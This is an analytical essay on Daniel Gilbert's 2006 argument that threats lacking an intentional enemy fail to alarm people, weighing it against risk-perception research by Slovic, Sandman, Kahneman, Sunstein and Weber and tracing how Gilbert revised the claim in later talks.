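# Daniel Gilbert's argument that threats without an intentional enemy fail to alarm

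## What was known about public fear of risks before 2006

In July 2006 the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that climate change fails to alarm people because it has no hostile agent behind it, breaks no moral rule, lies in the future and develops slowly. His argument also bears on some risks from artificial intelligence that have no enemy behind them. It can be read in two ways. The stronger, the necessity reading, is that a threat without an enemy does not alarm people. The weaker, the contribution reading, is that an enemy adds to alarm when other things are equal, but people can become alarmed without one. A single hazard that frightens people with no enemy behind it is enough to refute the necessity reading. An experiment can support the contribution reading without bearing on the necessity reading.

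By then psychologists had been studying for nearly thirty years why people fear some hazards and shrug at others.

### Fear does not follow the death toll

In the EPA Journal's *Risk Communication* (1987), the risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman wrote that ranking environmental risks by deaths per year gives a very different order from ranking them by public alarm. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, almost certainly killed more Americans each year than all the toxic waste dumps on the federal clean-up list. Yet millions of people who worried deeply about toxic waste chose not to test their homes for radon.

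In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked three groups of lay people and a group of experts to score the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The least risky item got a 10, and an item twenty times as risky got a 200. The experts' scores correlated so closely with technical estimates of annual deaths that they seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Lay people's scores correlated only moderately with deaths. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while experts ranked it twentieth.

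Ignorance of the death figures explains little of this. *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) reports that when lay people are asked to estimate annual deaths, their answers are somewhat like the technical estimates, but they judge risk on other grounds. For nuclear power, one of those grounds was the potential for disaster. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, whereas an official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. But disaster potential mattered little for most of the other hazards, so the researchers needed a more general explanation.

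Their method became known as the psychometric paradigm. People rate many hazards on a set of qualities, and researchers use statistics to find which qualities go with high perceived risk. The 1979 study used nine, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new and whether they dread it. Ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap is to be fatal, together with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' scores.

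Many of the qualities go together, so risks that people run voluntarily also tend to seem familiar and controllable to them. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, used 15 qualities to place 81 hazards on a map with two axes. One axis, "dread risk", combines dread with lack of control, fatal or catastrophic consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The other, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Dread risk mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on it, the more risk people saw and the stricter the regulation they wanted.

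Neither the nine qualities nor the fifteen include whether anybody means to cause the harm, so this research could not test the contribution reading. It is awkward for the necessity reading all the same. Nobody runs a nuclear power station in order to hurt the neighbours, and two lay groups still ranked it as the riskiest thing on the list, while rating its harms as delayed. (A high score on a questionnaire is some way short of alarm, but it is certainly not calm.)

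After the attacks of September 2001, Slovic and Weber distinguished terrorism from natural disasters and from technical failure or human error because it involves "an intelligent and motivated opponent". They still expected it to fall in the extreme corner of the same map, high on both dread and the unknown, but knew of no recent study that had tested this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later disputed how much the psychometric account explains.

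### Feelings, examples and outrage

The affect heuristic is one explanation of how people come to fear a hazard. Affect is the feeling that something is good or bad, and people who use the heuristic judge risk by that feeling instead of working through probabilities and consequences. Slovic and Weber connect it to a fast, automatic mode of thought based on associations, which works alongside a slower one based on rules. When the two conflict, people usually follow the feeling. Sunstein (2003) described a consequence of this in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*. When people feel strong emotion, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and lose sight of how likely it is.

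Another shortcut is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, psychologists told people how many Americans die in motor accidents each year and asked them to estimate the toll of 40 other causes of death. People mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they made serious errors, many of which fit the heuristic. Sandman similarly noted that anyone who remembers the gas leak at Bhopal in India can easily imagine another chemical disaster. People have no such memory of a danger without precedent, whether or not an enemy is behind it.

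Experience can also make people less alarmed. Slovic and Weber note that people who learn about a rare disaster from their own repeated choices, in which it mostly doesn't happen, tend to give it too little weight, while those who read a description of it tend to give it too much.

Sandman's own contribution was the word "outrage". He called the death rate "hazard" and everything else that makes a risk alarming "outrage", and defined risk as the sum of the two. Risk assessors usually use "risk" for what Sandman called hazard. AIHA (2024), an American association for occupational health specialists, explains in a re-examination of the formula that the plus sign was a simplification for lay readers. Outrage in Sandman's sense is broader than anger. In *Twelve Principal Outrage Components*, Sandman (1991) counts unfamiliarity and dread among its sources, as well as coercion, unfairness, control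 by others, industrial rather than natural origin, and moral relevance.

This list also omits hostile intent, the aim of causing harm. An attack would still set off several of the twelve, since its victims did not choose it, cannot control it and think it wrong, but a polluting factory would too. Sandman observed that over two decades American society had come to see pollution as evil as well as harmful, so a threat can offend people morally even when no one intends to hurt them.

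Researchers disagree about whether any of this is an error. Sandman held that outrage is part of what people properly mean by risk. Slovic and Weber go further and deny that there is an "objective risk" for the public to get wrong. Even measuring deaths involves a choice of values, since measuring lost life expectancy gives more weight to the young than simply counting bodies. Sunstein is more critical of the public and thinks that neglecting probability can lead to unjustified or even counterproductive regulation. Gilbert's complaint that people are too calm about climate change requires some standard for how alarmed they should be, which would be hard to state under a fairly strong version of Sandman's view.

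### Four ways for a town to lose its water

It is easy to confuse harm caused by people with harm caused by an enemy. Suppose a town of 5,000 wakes up without running water. The loss is the same whatever the cause.

| Kind of cause | What happened | Did people cause it? | Did they expect it? | Did they want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural event | A drought emptied the reservoir | No | – | – |
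| Accident | A road crew cut through the main pipe | Yes | No | No |
| Foreseen side effect | A bottling company pumped the wells dry for profit, knowing that it would | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage | Someone blew up the pumping station to make the town suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the saboteur has hostile intent. The bottling company would be happy if the town found water elsewhere, but most people would still call what it did wrong, and the town has somebody to blame. Greenhouse emissions from burning fuel are like the bottling company's case, at least once the people burning the fuel know what it does.

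To find out what an enemy adds, a researcher should compare the saboteur with the bottling company. Many experiments compare only two kinds of cause, often not these two. Drought and sabotage differ in human involvement, foresight and hostility, so any of the three could explain a strong reaction to the sabotage. Comparing drought with the bottling company doesn't test the effect of hostility.

### What studies count as alarm

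For the purposes of Gilbert's argument, alarm is heightened worry or anger about a threat that moves people to act or demand action. Each study measures part of this. Some researchers ask people how worried or angry they are. Others ask them to estimate the damage or say whether they would support a policy, and a few measure how much money people pledge in a survey or actually spend.

People can have one of these reactions without the others. The drought may badly worry the town's residents without giving them anyone to be angry with. If engineers repair the sabotaged station by evening and the police have the culprit, the anger may last much longer than the worry. An estimate of damage is a judgement about facts, and a person can make a high one without much feeling. Expressing support for a policy on a questionnaire takes little effort. People can also stop acting while the danger remains.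 Slovic and Weber describe a "single action bias", in which people take one step against a risk and then stop, perhaps because that step was enough to quiet their fear.

Money is an especially noisy measure of people's judgments. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it. Their dollar awards were far more erratic, which the researchers considered typical of scales with no upper limit.

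### Early evidence that the cause matters

Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, had come to the question of causes through a dispute with economists, some of whom used surveys to price environmental damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent or undo it. In ordinary economic logic, the value of a seabird does not depend on what is killing it. Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found that people would pay significantly more when the cause of a harm was human, though the effect was not large. For instance, they offered more to save seabirds from oil spills than from a new epidemic disease.

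In that study the same people answered about both kinds of cause. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, repeated part of it with different people for each version. They recruited 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum in the summer of 1991 and showed them problems written like newspaper headlines, most with a one-sentence remedy. Some visitors said how much they would voluntarily contribute on a tax form. Others rated their support for government action from 0 to 4. For three problems, the researchers changed the cause but kept the remedy the same. The payments below are averages, with pledges above $100 counted as $100.

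| Problem | Cause in the headline | Average pledge | Share pledging anything | Support (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened dolphins | Pollution | $18.85 | 68% | 2.14 |
| | A new virus | $6.35 | 44% | 1.72 |
| Skin cancer in farm workers | Pesticides | $12.97 | 61% | 2.47 |
| | Sun exposure | $11.40 | 51% | 2.38 |
| Vanishing Australian mammals | Hunters | $8.49 | 55% | 1.83 |
| | Predators | $8.35 | 46% | 1.57 |

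Kahneman and Ritov called the effect of a problem's cause modest, and most of it came from the problem about dolphins. Across the three problems, the cause accounted for 1.3 percent of the variation in pledges, which was statistically significant, and 1.0 percent of the variation in support, which was not. I would not read much into that difference in significance, since about half as many people answered the support questions and the scores differed in the same direction every time. Because of a design error, the researchers could not compare importance ratings, which might have measured alarm more closely than pledges or support did.

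None of the six headlines describes an enemy. Pollution and pesticide poisoning are side effects of human activity. Hunters do kill on purpose, but they rarely aim to wipe out a species, and people pledged 14 cents more for mammals threatened by hunters than for mammals threatened by predators. The experiment therefore shows that a human cause can raise pledges somewhat, but it did not test the effect of hostile intent. It is also weak evidence against the reading that an enemy is necessary for alarm. Between 44 and 51 percent of people pledged money when the threat was a virus, sunlight or predators, but the dollars were hypothetical and a quarter of respondents also pledged something for Spanish moss.

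People may even be less willing to pay when there is a culprit. Of the 37 issues in the study, toxic chemical spills ranked first for importance but only thirtieth for the share of people willing to contribute. Kahneman and Ritov suspected that many refused because they did not think they should have to pay.

Thomas Brown, working with the US Forest Service, and several co-authors avoided the problem of money by asking people how serious a loss was. Brown, Nannini and colleagues (2002), in *Judged seriousness of environmental losses*, found that people judged losses with human causes more serious than identical natural ones. Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2005), in *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss is a matter of what caused it*, compared different human causes. People judged a loss, such as that of a herd of elk, most serious when illegal behaviour or carelessness had caused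 it, only slightly less serious when the cause was economic and population growth, and much less serious when the cause was natural.

People judged losses with natural and human causes very differently, but distinguished little among the human causes. Even the lawbreakers are not quite enemies, since a poacher wants the elk and doesn't particularly want to destroy the herd. Brown and colleagues suggested that natural losses seem less serious partly because they provoke no sense of violation, and partly because people think of them as unavoidable. If the second explanation accounts for most of the difference, people react mainly to the thought that somebody could have prevented the loss, and a careless road crew would provoke them nearly as much as a saboteur.

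## Gilbert's argument of 2006 and its later versions

Gilbert did not study climate change. In the summer of 2006 he had a bestseller, *Stumbling on Happiness*, about how badly people predict what will make them happy. An editor at the Los Angeles Times called to ask him why people weren't panicking if global warming was as devastating as Al Gore claimed. The editor rejected the explanation that people don't care about the future, since they quit smoking and save for retirement. In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a post on his Random House blog, Gilbert wrote that he might never have consciously considered the question before, but that the answers came quickly.

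The newspaper published Gilbert's essay on 2 July 2006 as *If only gay sex caused global warming*, and within three days someone had forwarded it to a mailing list about AI. The essay begins with a coming "attack" on the World Trade Center site by seawater from melting ice sheets, which Gilbert thought more likely in the next few decades than a terrorist setting off a shoe bomb on an aeroplane. Yet the American government was spending billions of dollars to fight terrorism and, by his account, essentially nothing to fight global warming. He attributed this to the human brain having evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks.

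### The four features

Global warming "lacks a mustache", Gilbert wrote, meaning that it has no villain. Humans are social animals whose survival has always depended on knowing what other people want and plan, so their brains are obsessed with people and their intentions. This was why Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed roughly nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people. Influenza is an accident of nature, whereas an anthrax attack is something a person does on purpose. (Critics later tested this example against Covid-19.)

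Gilbert also argued that climate change breaks no moral rule, or at least none that makes people feel sick or insulted. He thought people usually act on such feelings, for example by hitting each other or voting. All societies have moral rules about food and sex, he argued, but none has one about atmospheric chemistry. He expected millions of people would be protesting in the streets if eating kittens caused climate change.

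His third feature was immediacy. People duck within milliseconds when a baseball flies at them, because brains have been helping animals avoid immediate danger for several hundred million years. The ability to foresee a danger before it appears is only a few million years old, and Gilbert compared it to software that is still in testing. People have enough foresight to buy dental floss, but they still respond far more readily to a threat they face that afternoon than to one decades away.

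Gilbert's last condition for alarm was sudden onset. If a refrigerator's hum rose in pitch over several weeks, nobody in the house would notice. Los Angeles traffic had become much denser over a few decades and people had only grumbled, but Gilbert thought they would have shut down the city if the same change had happened in a single day. The examples differ in that nobody notices the hum changing, while drivers know the traffic is bad and have got used to it.

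Immediacy and sudden onset are different features, though they are also easy to confuse. An asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2060 would strike suddenly, but not for decades. The traffic in Gilbert's example had built up gradually and was already there.

### The argument in steps

Gilbert was writing for a newspaper and cited no studies. His argument needs five premises, two of which he left partly or wholly unstated.

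| Premise | What it needs as support | What the essay offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The brain has an evolved alarm that responds to threats with the four features | Experiments that change one feature at a time, and signs that people don't simply learn the response | Illustrations, such as anthrax and the baseball |
| 2. Terrorism has the four features | Evidence about how people see future attacks as well as past ones | An assertion, with September 2001 as the example |
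| 3. Climate change lacks them | Evidence that people see it as distant, gradual and morally neutral | An assertion, with illustrations |
| 4. When the alarm stays silent, people do little | Evidence that alarm leads to action and that little else does | A contrast in government spending, without figures for climate |
| 5. Climate change is the greater danger | Estimates of probability and damage for both threats | A comparison of odds, without a source |

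If all five are true, people do less about climate change than the danger warrants, and the missing features explain why.

The claim about terrorism is weaker than it sounds. The attacks of 2001 were sudden, but in 2006 the next attack and the flooding of Manhattan both lay at unknown dates in the future. Gilbert was comparing an attack that Americans had watched on television with a flood they had to imagine.

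Gilbert was right that climate change has no enemy behind it. He put this more exactly in *Why our Brains Don't Fear Climate Change Enough* (2024), an interview with the psychologist Laurie Santos for her podcast The Happiness Lab. Nobody is trying to melt the ice caps, he said, and the warming is incidental to what people are really doing. That makes it a foreseen side effect, like the bottling company's emptying of the town's wells. His 2006 claim that climate change violates no moral rule is less convincing. People can apply an old rule against poisoning the neighbours to a new poison, and Sandman had noticed years earlier that Americans had come to see pollution as evil.

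Gilbert asked why people are less worried about global warming, but his main evidence was government spending. Governments have many reasons to spend money besides public worry.

Gilbert told Santos that how alarmed people ought to be depends on how likely a threat is and how bad it would be, a standard he credited to the mathematicians Pascal and Fermat. This is close to the experts' view of risk in Slovic's studies, and Sandman would have said that it leaves out half of what people properly mean by "risk".

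### Whether an enemy is necessary or only adds to alarm

Gilbert asked in the essay why people are "less worried about the more likely disaster". This question is comparative, so the contribution reading is enough to answer it. But his answer often sounds absolute. He wrote that global warming "fails to trip the brain's alarm", as if the alarm either rings or doesn't, and that "the smallest action captures our attention in a way that the largest accident doesn't". Lines like these suggest the necessity reading.

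On the necessity reading, even a sudden accident next door should leave people calm, whereas on the contribution reading it could frighten them more than a plot that will take fifty years. The contribution reading is much easier to defend but explains less. If the lack of an enemy lowers alarm about climate change only a little, most of the calm must have some other cause. Nobody can tell whether this is so without knowing how large the effect is.

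Gilbert's own examples support the contribution reading. The table shows which features each example has, on a plain reading, and how he expected people to react to it.

| Example | Enemy | Moral offence | Immediate | Sudden | Reaction Gilbert described or expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Crushing force" |
| Lightning makes two planes crash into a skyscraper | No | No | Yes | Yes | Few people could name the date |
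| Eating kittens warms the planet | No | Yes | No | No | Millions protest |
| Global warming takes out an eye now and then | No | No | Yes | Yes | Regulators stamp it out |
| Decades of traffic growth arrive in one day | No | No | Yes | Yes | Citizens shut down the city |
| Climate change as it is | No | No | No | No | Calm |

Gilbert expected an uproar if eating kittens warmed the planet, and he expected one over the traffic jam, although the people eating kittens wouldn't be trying to cause warming and the drivers wouldn't mean any harm. If he was right, a threat can alarm people without an intentional enemy. The necessity reading is then reduced to the much weaker claim that a threat must have at least one of the four features.

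Gilbert's lightning and traffic examples are hard to reconcile. They have the same features, but he expected people to forget the lightning crash and call in the National Guard over the traffic. Perhaps he meant that people would be horrified by the crash and later forget its date, but then the example is about memory and gives little evidence about alarm.

Comparing terrorism with climate change cannot isolate the effect of an intentional enemy, because on Gilbert's account the two threats differ on all four features. The comparison covers only two of the sixteen possible combinations of those features. Any one feature, or any group of them acting together, could explain the difference in alarm. That leaves fifteen explanations that fit equally well, seven of which do not involve an enemy.

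The lightning example is a better comparison because the crash stays the same. But removing the hijackers removes the moral offence as well as the hostile intent, and Gilbert was only guessing at the result.

### The evolutionary premise

Gilbert wrote that the greatest threat to our ancestors "was a man with a stick". Studies of how hunter-gatherers die support this only in part. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* reports high levels of violence between people among the Hiwi of Venezuela and suggests that the Hiwi may represent Stone Age conditions better than other foraging groups do. Death rates in those other groups were lower, and disease caused a larger share of the deaths. If those groups are the better guide, disease rivaled human violence as a threat to our ancestors.

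Evolution could still have made people especially sensitive to hostile agents, even if violence was not the main cause of death. To show that it did, researchers would need to find that people react more strongly to a hostile agent than to an equally dangerous thing with no intentions, and that they do so without having learned to. The reaction would also have to be fear or anger, since people notice many things quickly without being alarmed by them.

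Most of the relevant experiments measure noticing. According to the animate monitoring hypothesis, humans evolved to attend first to anything that can move by itself. *Early Attention to Animacy* describes the original test. Adults saw a natural scene for a quarter of a second, then a blank screen, then either the same scene or a version with one object removed. This sequence repeated until they spotted the change. They noticed changes to animate things faster and more often than changes to inanimate ones, including vehicles. Because vehicles also move and can kill, familiarity with modern dangers does not explain the result.

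The advantage for animals in change detection may have a simpler explanation. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, replaced the animals in the original photographs with artefacts in the same places, and the advantage shifted to the artefacts. Apparently the surrounding scene had made the animals easy to spot. Loucks, Reise and colleagues (2023), in *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, found in a search task that people spot mammals faster than inanimate objects, but not other animals such as birds, reptiles and insects. Neither study tested how people respond to hostility. The writer George Marshall came closer to that question in an article quoted in Vice's *Apocalypse Neuro*, noting that children as young as three can tell a deliberate attack from an accident. But they may still find both frightening.

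Snakes complicate Gilbert's argument. *Testing the snake-detection hypothesis* describes an experiment on macaque monkeys that had never encountered a snake. Some of their neurons responded faster and more strongly to pictures of snakes than to angry monkey faces, although an angry face is a much better sign of a hostile agent. But Dinh, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala*, found neurons that were especially sensitive to both. In *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain*, babies of seven to ten months showed stronger brain responses to snakes than to frogs or caterpillars.

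Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, recorded the skin responses of 119 people to pictures of snakes, heights, airborne disease and firearms. Heights produced reactions most often, followed by snakes. A defender of Gilbert could count a snake as an agent of a sort, but hardly a cliff. Strong fear of nature is also not rare. *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes* cites a survey of 124,902 adults in 25 countries, in which 3.8 percent had a phobia of animals, 2.8 percent of high places and 2.3 percent of still water or weather events such as storms.

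Disease is an even harder case for Gilbert's argument, because he used influenza as his example of a killer that people ignore. Landová, Polák and colleagues (2025), in *Imprint of ancestral and modern threats in human mind*, describe two evolved systems of defence, one that produces fear of predators and other people and one that produces disgust at possible sources of infection. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* adds that coughing, foul smells and odd-looking skin set off the second system, which errs on the side of false alarms. So people have an evolved alarm for germs, but it responds to cues such as a stranger's cough and not to an annual death toll. People may be calm about influenza because they rarely meet such cues, in which case the lack of an enemy has little to do with it.

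Modern dangers can also provoke strong fear. *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats* reports unexpectedly strong fear of car crashes and electricity, and suggests that immediacy and the prospect of physical harm might explain it. That explanation fits Gilbert's third feature well, but electricity has no hostile intent. The evidence points to several evolved sensitivities, some of which a hostile person can trigger. This is easily compatible with the contribution reading but very hard to reconcile with the necessity reading.

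### What Gilbert changed

Gilbert continued to make the argument in talks and interviews, and the first feature became broader. In October 2007 he told the Pop!Tech conference that global warming has no face, according to Zuckerman's notes in *Pop!Tech* (2007). By then he also used the acronym PAIN for the threats people are good at sensing, which are personal, abrupt, immoral and happening now. A threat can have a face without hostile intent, since the captain of a tanker that runs aground may have meant no harm. A later commentary in the Niverville Citizen, a Canadian newspaper, took "personal" to cover threats from "a human or other predator", which would include snakes.

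Gilbert was more absolute in some of his talks than in the essay. In a lecture quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Battling Our Brains* (2008), he called climate change a threat that our brains are "uniquely unsuited" to do anything about. In his 2014 Athens talk, *It's the end of the world as we know it*, he replaced PAIN with four words beginning with I: intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. He plainly stated the necessity reading there, saying that threats with these features attract attention and make people react, and "threats that lack these features do not".

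He had opened the same talk with a counterexample. In 1896, Londoners founded a society to prevent premature burial and lobbied for expensive laws against it, although premature burial almost never happened. Gilbert told the story to show that people can treat small threats as big ones. But the Londoners were alarmed by a possible accident, in which a doctor mistakes a living patient for a dead one, and not by an enemy.

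In the Athens talk, Gilbert added laboratory evidence, including experiments in which people got angry at an unfair offer from another person but didn't mind the same offer from a computer. He also distinguished reacting from acting. People can respond to threats that lack the four features, he said, but only through effort. He had already shown some faith in effort in a 2011 comment for *Nature*. In the passage that Bownds (2011) excerpted in *Our brains are hard-wired to make poor choices about harm prevention*, Gilbert wrote that a five-minute lesson can improve people's decisions a month later. In the Athens version, an enemy might be necessary for the automatic alarm but not for action, which is a real retreat from the premise that people do little when the alarm isn't triggered.

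By 2019 Gilbert had softened his wording. In *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*, he told NPR's Ailsa Chang that the brain is "especially attuned to threats from agents", and agreed when she added "creatures" to people. "Especially" fits the contribution reading, in which an agent adds to alarm but isn't required for it. Chang asked about Greta Thunberg, the teenage activist who had told world leaders that their inaction wronged the young. Gilbert replied that of course this was effective, since nobody could name another 16-year-old whose speech they were discussing. But the speech's fame is poor evidence that it alarmed anyone. Thunberg was also accusing her elders of caring more about money than about the damage, which is a moral charge but doesn't make them enemies in Gilbert's original sense.

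Chang then brought up farmers with ruined crops and people in places with more extreme weather, for whom climate change had arrived. Gilbert answered that these people were up in arms "exactly as the theory predicts", because climate change was already affecting them personally, but that they were still a very small minority.

Whether the theory predicts a farmer's alarm at weather that ruins crops depends on how the theory is read. If alarm requires an intentional enemy, the farmer should have stayed calm, because the weather is no more hostile than it was in 2006. If immediacy raises alarm on its own, the farmer's reaction is expected. But a theory with four features and no stated weights can fit nearly any result, because at least one feature is usually present when people are alarmed and at least one is usually missing when they are calm. To make a prediction that could fail, Gilbert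 would have had to say in advance how much each feature counts.

In the 2024 interview Gilbert went back to saying that climate change has "none of the features" that trigger the brain's response to threats, but several of his other remarks don't fit that claim. He said that the damage was finally arriving and that people were paying more attention, though no villain had appeared. He also described moral offence as intertwined with intention, which makes it harder to count them as separate features. Moral harms come from agents, he said, and are more like insults than injuries. Yet he granted that people are outraged when an oil company's tanker hits an iceberg and spills its oil, an injury that nobody intended.

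Santos asked whether activists could give the threat a face by naming culprits, as students at Yale had done with their university's president. Gilbert doubted that it had worked. He wasn't sure that naming the head of Exxon made people any angrier than naming the company, and he guessed that most of the public don't see such a person as the evil actor behind the problem. If so, naming a culprit isn't enough to alarm people, who would also have to believe that the person means them harm.

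His view of the remedy had changed most. In 2006 he had cited retirement accounts as proof that people can act on a distant threat. Now he said that hardly any Americans would save for retirement if it were left to persuasion, and that many do because employers withhold part of their pay. He wanted a similar approach to the climate, with voters electing governments that would end the use of fossil fuels, and he thought fixing the problem involved "a lot less psychology" than politics. Voters would still need some reason to elect such a government, but the policy could then keep working even if no one felt alarmed.

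## Rival explanations of why terrorism alarmed more than climate change, 2006 to 2012

Like Gilbert, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had written about probability neglect, compared terrorism and climate change in 2006. His working paper, *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, was published in the Columbia Law Review in 2007. Sunstein noted that the Iraq war was costing the United States more than the expected price of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases that the country refused to ratify. Gilbert had explained this sort of contrast with one alarm and four triggers, but Sunstein considered several explanations, only one of which involves an enemy.

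When pollsters asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, almost none named terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, and nearly half did afterwards. The question measures what is on people's minds, which is only a rough guide to how frightened they are. Yet in a small survey that Sunstein ran at a law school, 73 percent of respondents ranked climate change as the more serious problem and 27 percent chose terrorism. These respondents don't represent the American public, but their answers show that people can consider a threat without an enemy more serious than terrorism, though not that it alarmed them.

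### What Americans stood to gain

Perhaps Americans were simply paying for what would protect them. Sunstein made the economic part of this case in another article, *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), which compares the Kyoto Protocol on climate change with the earlier Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Prominent analyses suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it would gain. The country would gain very little by complying alone, and on some of the most influential estimates it would lose even if every other party complied. An American could be very worried about warming and still reject the treaty on those terms. Gilbert doesn't account for this possibility, because he treats inaction as a sign of calm.

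Sunstein argued that officials across the political spectrum had believed the estimates. He did not vouch for them himself, and he cited critics who thought they understated the benefits of acting.

National interests can explain differences between countries that an evolved alarm response common to all people cannot. Orszag and Dinan (2008) noted in a comment on Sunstein's article that the United States supported controls on ozone-depleting chemicals early and strongly but opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases. Britain was much more reluctant about the ozone treaty but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. Americans and Britons presumably inherited the same alarm response, so something else must explain why the United States was more willing to act on ozone and Britain on greenhouse gases.

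The explanation is weaker as an account of public opinion, because few voters had read any estimates. The attacks taught Americans something about what terrorists could do, so some increase in concern was reasonable, but Sunstein did not think a sober reading of the evidence explained all of it. In the Columbia article, he argued that the public does a rough, intuitive cost-benefit analysis. Americans believed that fighting terrorism would bring large benefits soon at an acceptable cost, and that fighting climate change would not. He thought these beliefs owed a lot to the availability heuristic, probability neglect, outrage and myopia.

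### Two explanations that predict too little

Sunstein thought that the psychometric research on dread and the unknown failed to explain why terrorism alarmed people more than climate change, since by its criteria climate change should alarm them at least as much. Nobody can opt out of a warming planet or control it alone, the damage could be catastrophic, and those who suffer most may have contributed least. Slovic and Weber had expected terrorism to fall in the extreme corner of the risk map, but climate change seems to belong there too.

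A defender of the theory could reply that the positions on Slovic's map come from people's own ratings, while Sunstein was working out what the ratings ought to be. If people don't dread climate change, it will score low on dread however catastrophic it is. This reply saves the theory, but pointing out that people don't dread climate change does little to explain why they don't fear it.

Sunstein had the same complaint about affect. Terrorism certainly gives people a stronger bad feeling than climate change does, but that only describes the difference he was trying to explain, without showing where the feeling comes from. Wording can change it a little. Elke Weber, Slovic's co-author on extreme events, cited research in which reports of "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used the scientific name. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*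 (2006), she also observed that even "global warming", a more emotional label than "climate change", has no particularly frightening associations.

### The memory of an attack

Sunstein put more trust in the availability heuristic. After September 2001 Americans could easily recall a terrorist attack, but hardly anyone had a comparable memory of climate change. Availability can explain when the polls changed, but the presence of an enemy alone cannot. Before the attacks almost nobody named terrorism as the country's main problem, even though terrorists had exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in 1993 and the FBI had put Osama bin Laden on its ten most wanted list in 1999. Over the year after the attacks the share who named terrorism fell sharply, although bin Laden was still free.

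All of this is compatible with the necessity reading, under which alarm requires an enemy but an enemy may not be enough. Gilbert could add that a plot becomes immediate only when somebody carries it out. But the comparison shows that public concern can change enormously while the enemy stays the same, so the presence of an enemy explains only part of the alarm about terrorism.

According to the availability explanation, a memorable disaster should raise concern even if it was an accident, and the concern should fade with the memory. Gilbert's argument does not predict this. A disaster can raise concern about climate change in this way only if people connect the two. Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people in 2005, but it raised less alarm about climate change than the September 2001 attacks had raised about terrorism, because a hurricane could have happened without climate change,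 while the attacks were plainly terrorism.

Probability neglect can explain why alarm about terrorism stays high when the odds of an attack are low, and why a calm person might dismiss a climate catastrophe as too unlikely to bother with. But it cannot explain how the alarm starts, because people have to feel strongly before they neglect the odds.

Sunstein and Gilbert agree most on myopia, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. Weber looked more closely at how it works. People care much more about whether a loss comes now or in a year than about whether it comes in five years or in six. Weber thought that economists' formula for this pattern mostly restated it. She preferred a theory by the psychologists Trope and Liberman, who suggest that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. People picture flooded streets and a packed car when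 a hurricane is due tomorrow, but they think of coastal flooding in 2050 only in general terms. They then weigh a vivid sacrifice now against an abstract benefit later, and can choose badly whether or not the threat has an intentional enemy behind it.

### The Goldstein effect

Like Gilbert with his missing moustache, Sunstein argued that a threat causes more public concern when it has a definite human face. He called this the "Goldstein effect", after Emmanuel Goldstein, the traitor in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* whose face the regime shows its citizens every day so that they can scream at it. Bin Laden gave terrorism a face, and for a time so did Saddam Hussein. Climate change comes from the ordinary activities of an enormous number of people, so no one person can represent it. Sunstein linked the effect to outrage, which people feel more readily towards a wrongdoer than towards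 a process.

The Goldstein effect is close to Gilbert's claim, but the two have different implications for the anthrax letters of 2001, one of Gilbert's own examples. Somebody had meant to hurt people, but the FBI did not publicly identify the person it held responsible until 2008. On Gilbert's account, the letters already had everything needed to frighten people. The Goldstein effect implies that they would have been even more frightening if Americans had known whom to hate. It also suggests that activists could gain something by naming an oil executive as an enemy, though Gilbert came to doubt this.

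Sunstein gave the perpetrator a modest role in his explanation. He listed outrage as one of four psychological factors without saying how much each contributes, and his forecast did not depend on an enemy. He expected Americans to support serious action on climate change only if it became cheap enough, or if new information, perhaps from a striking disaster, convinced them that they had much to gain fairly soon. Someone who believed that alarm requires an enemy would expect people to stay calm even after such a disaster.

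Sunstein's article fits the contribution reading but offers little independent evidence for it, because it compares the same two threats as Gilbert's essay. Isolating the effect of an enemy requires laboratory experiments.

### Learning from experience

Weber offered a different explanation in 2006 for why global warming does not yet scare people. She argued that people take precautions when they are worried, and that experiencing bad consequences themselves worries them more than experts' statistics do. As evidence that worry matters, she cited a survey by Hersch and Viscusi in which national differences in worry about global warming were associated with differences in willingness to pay more for petrol to protect the environment.

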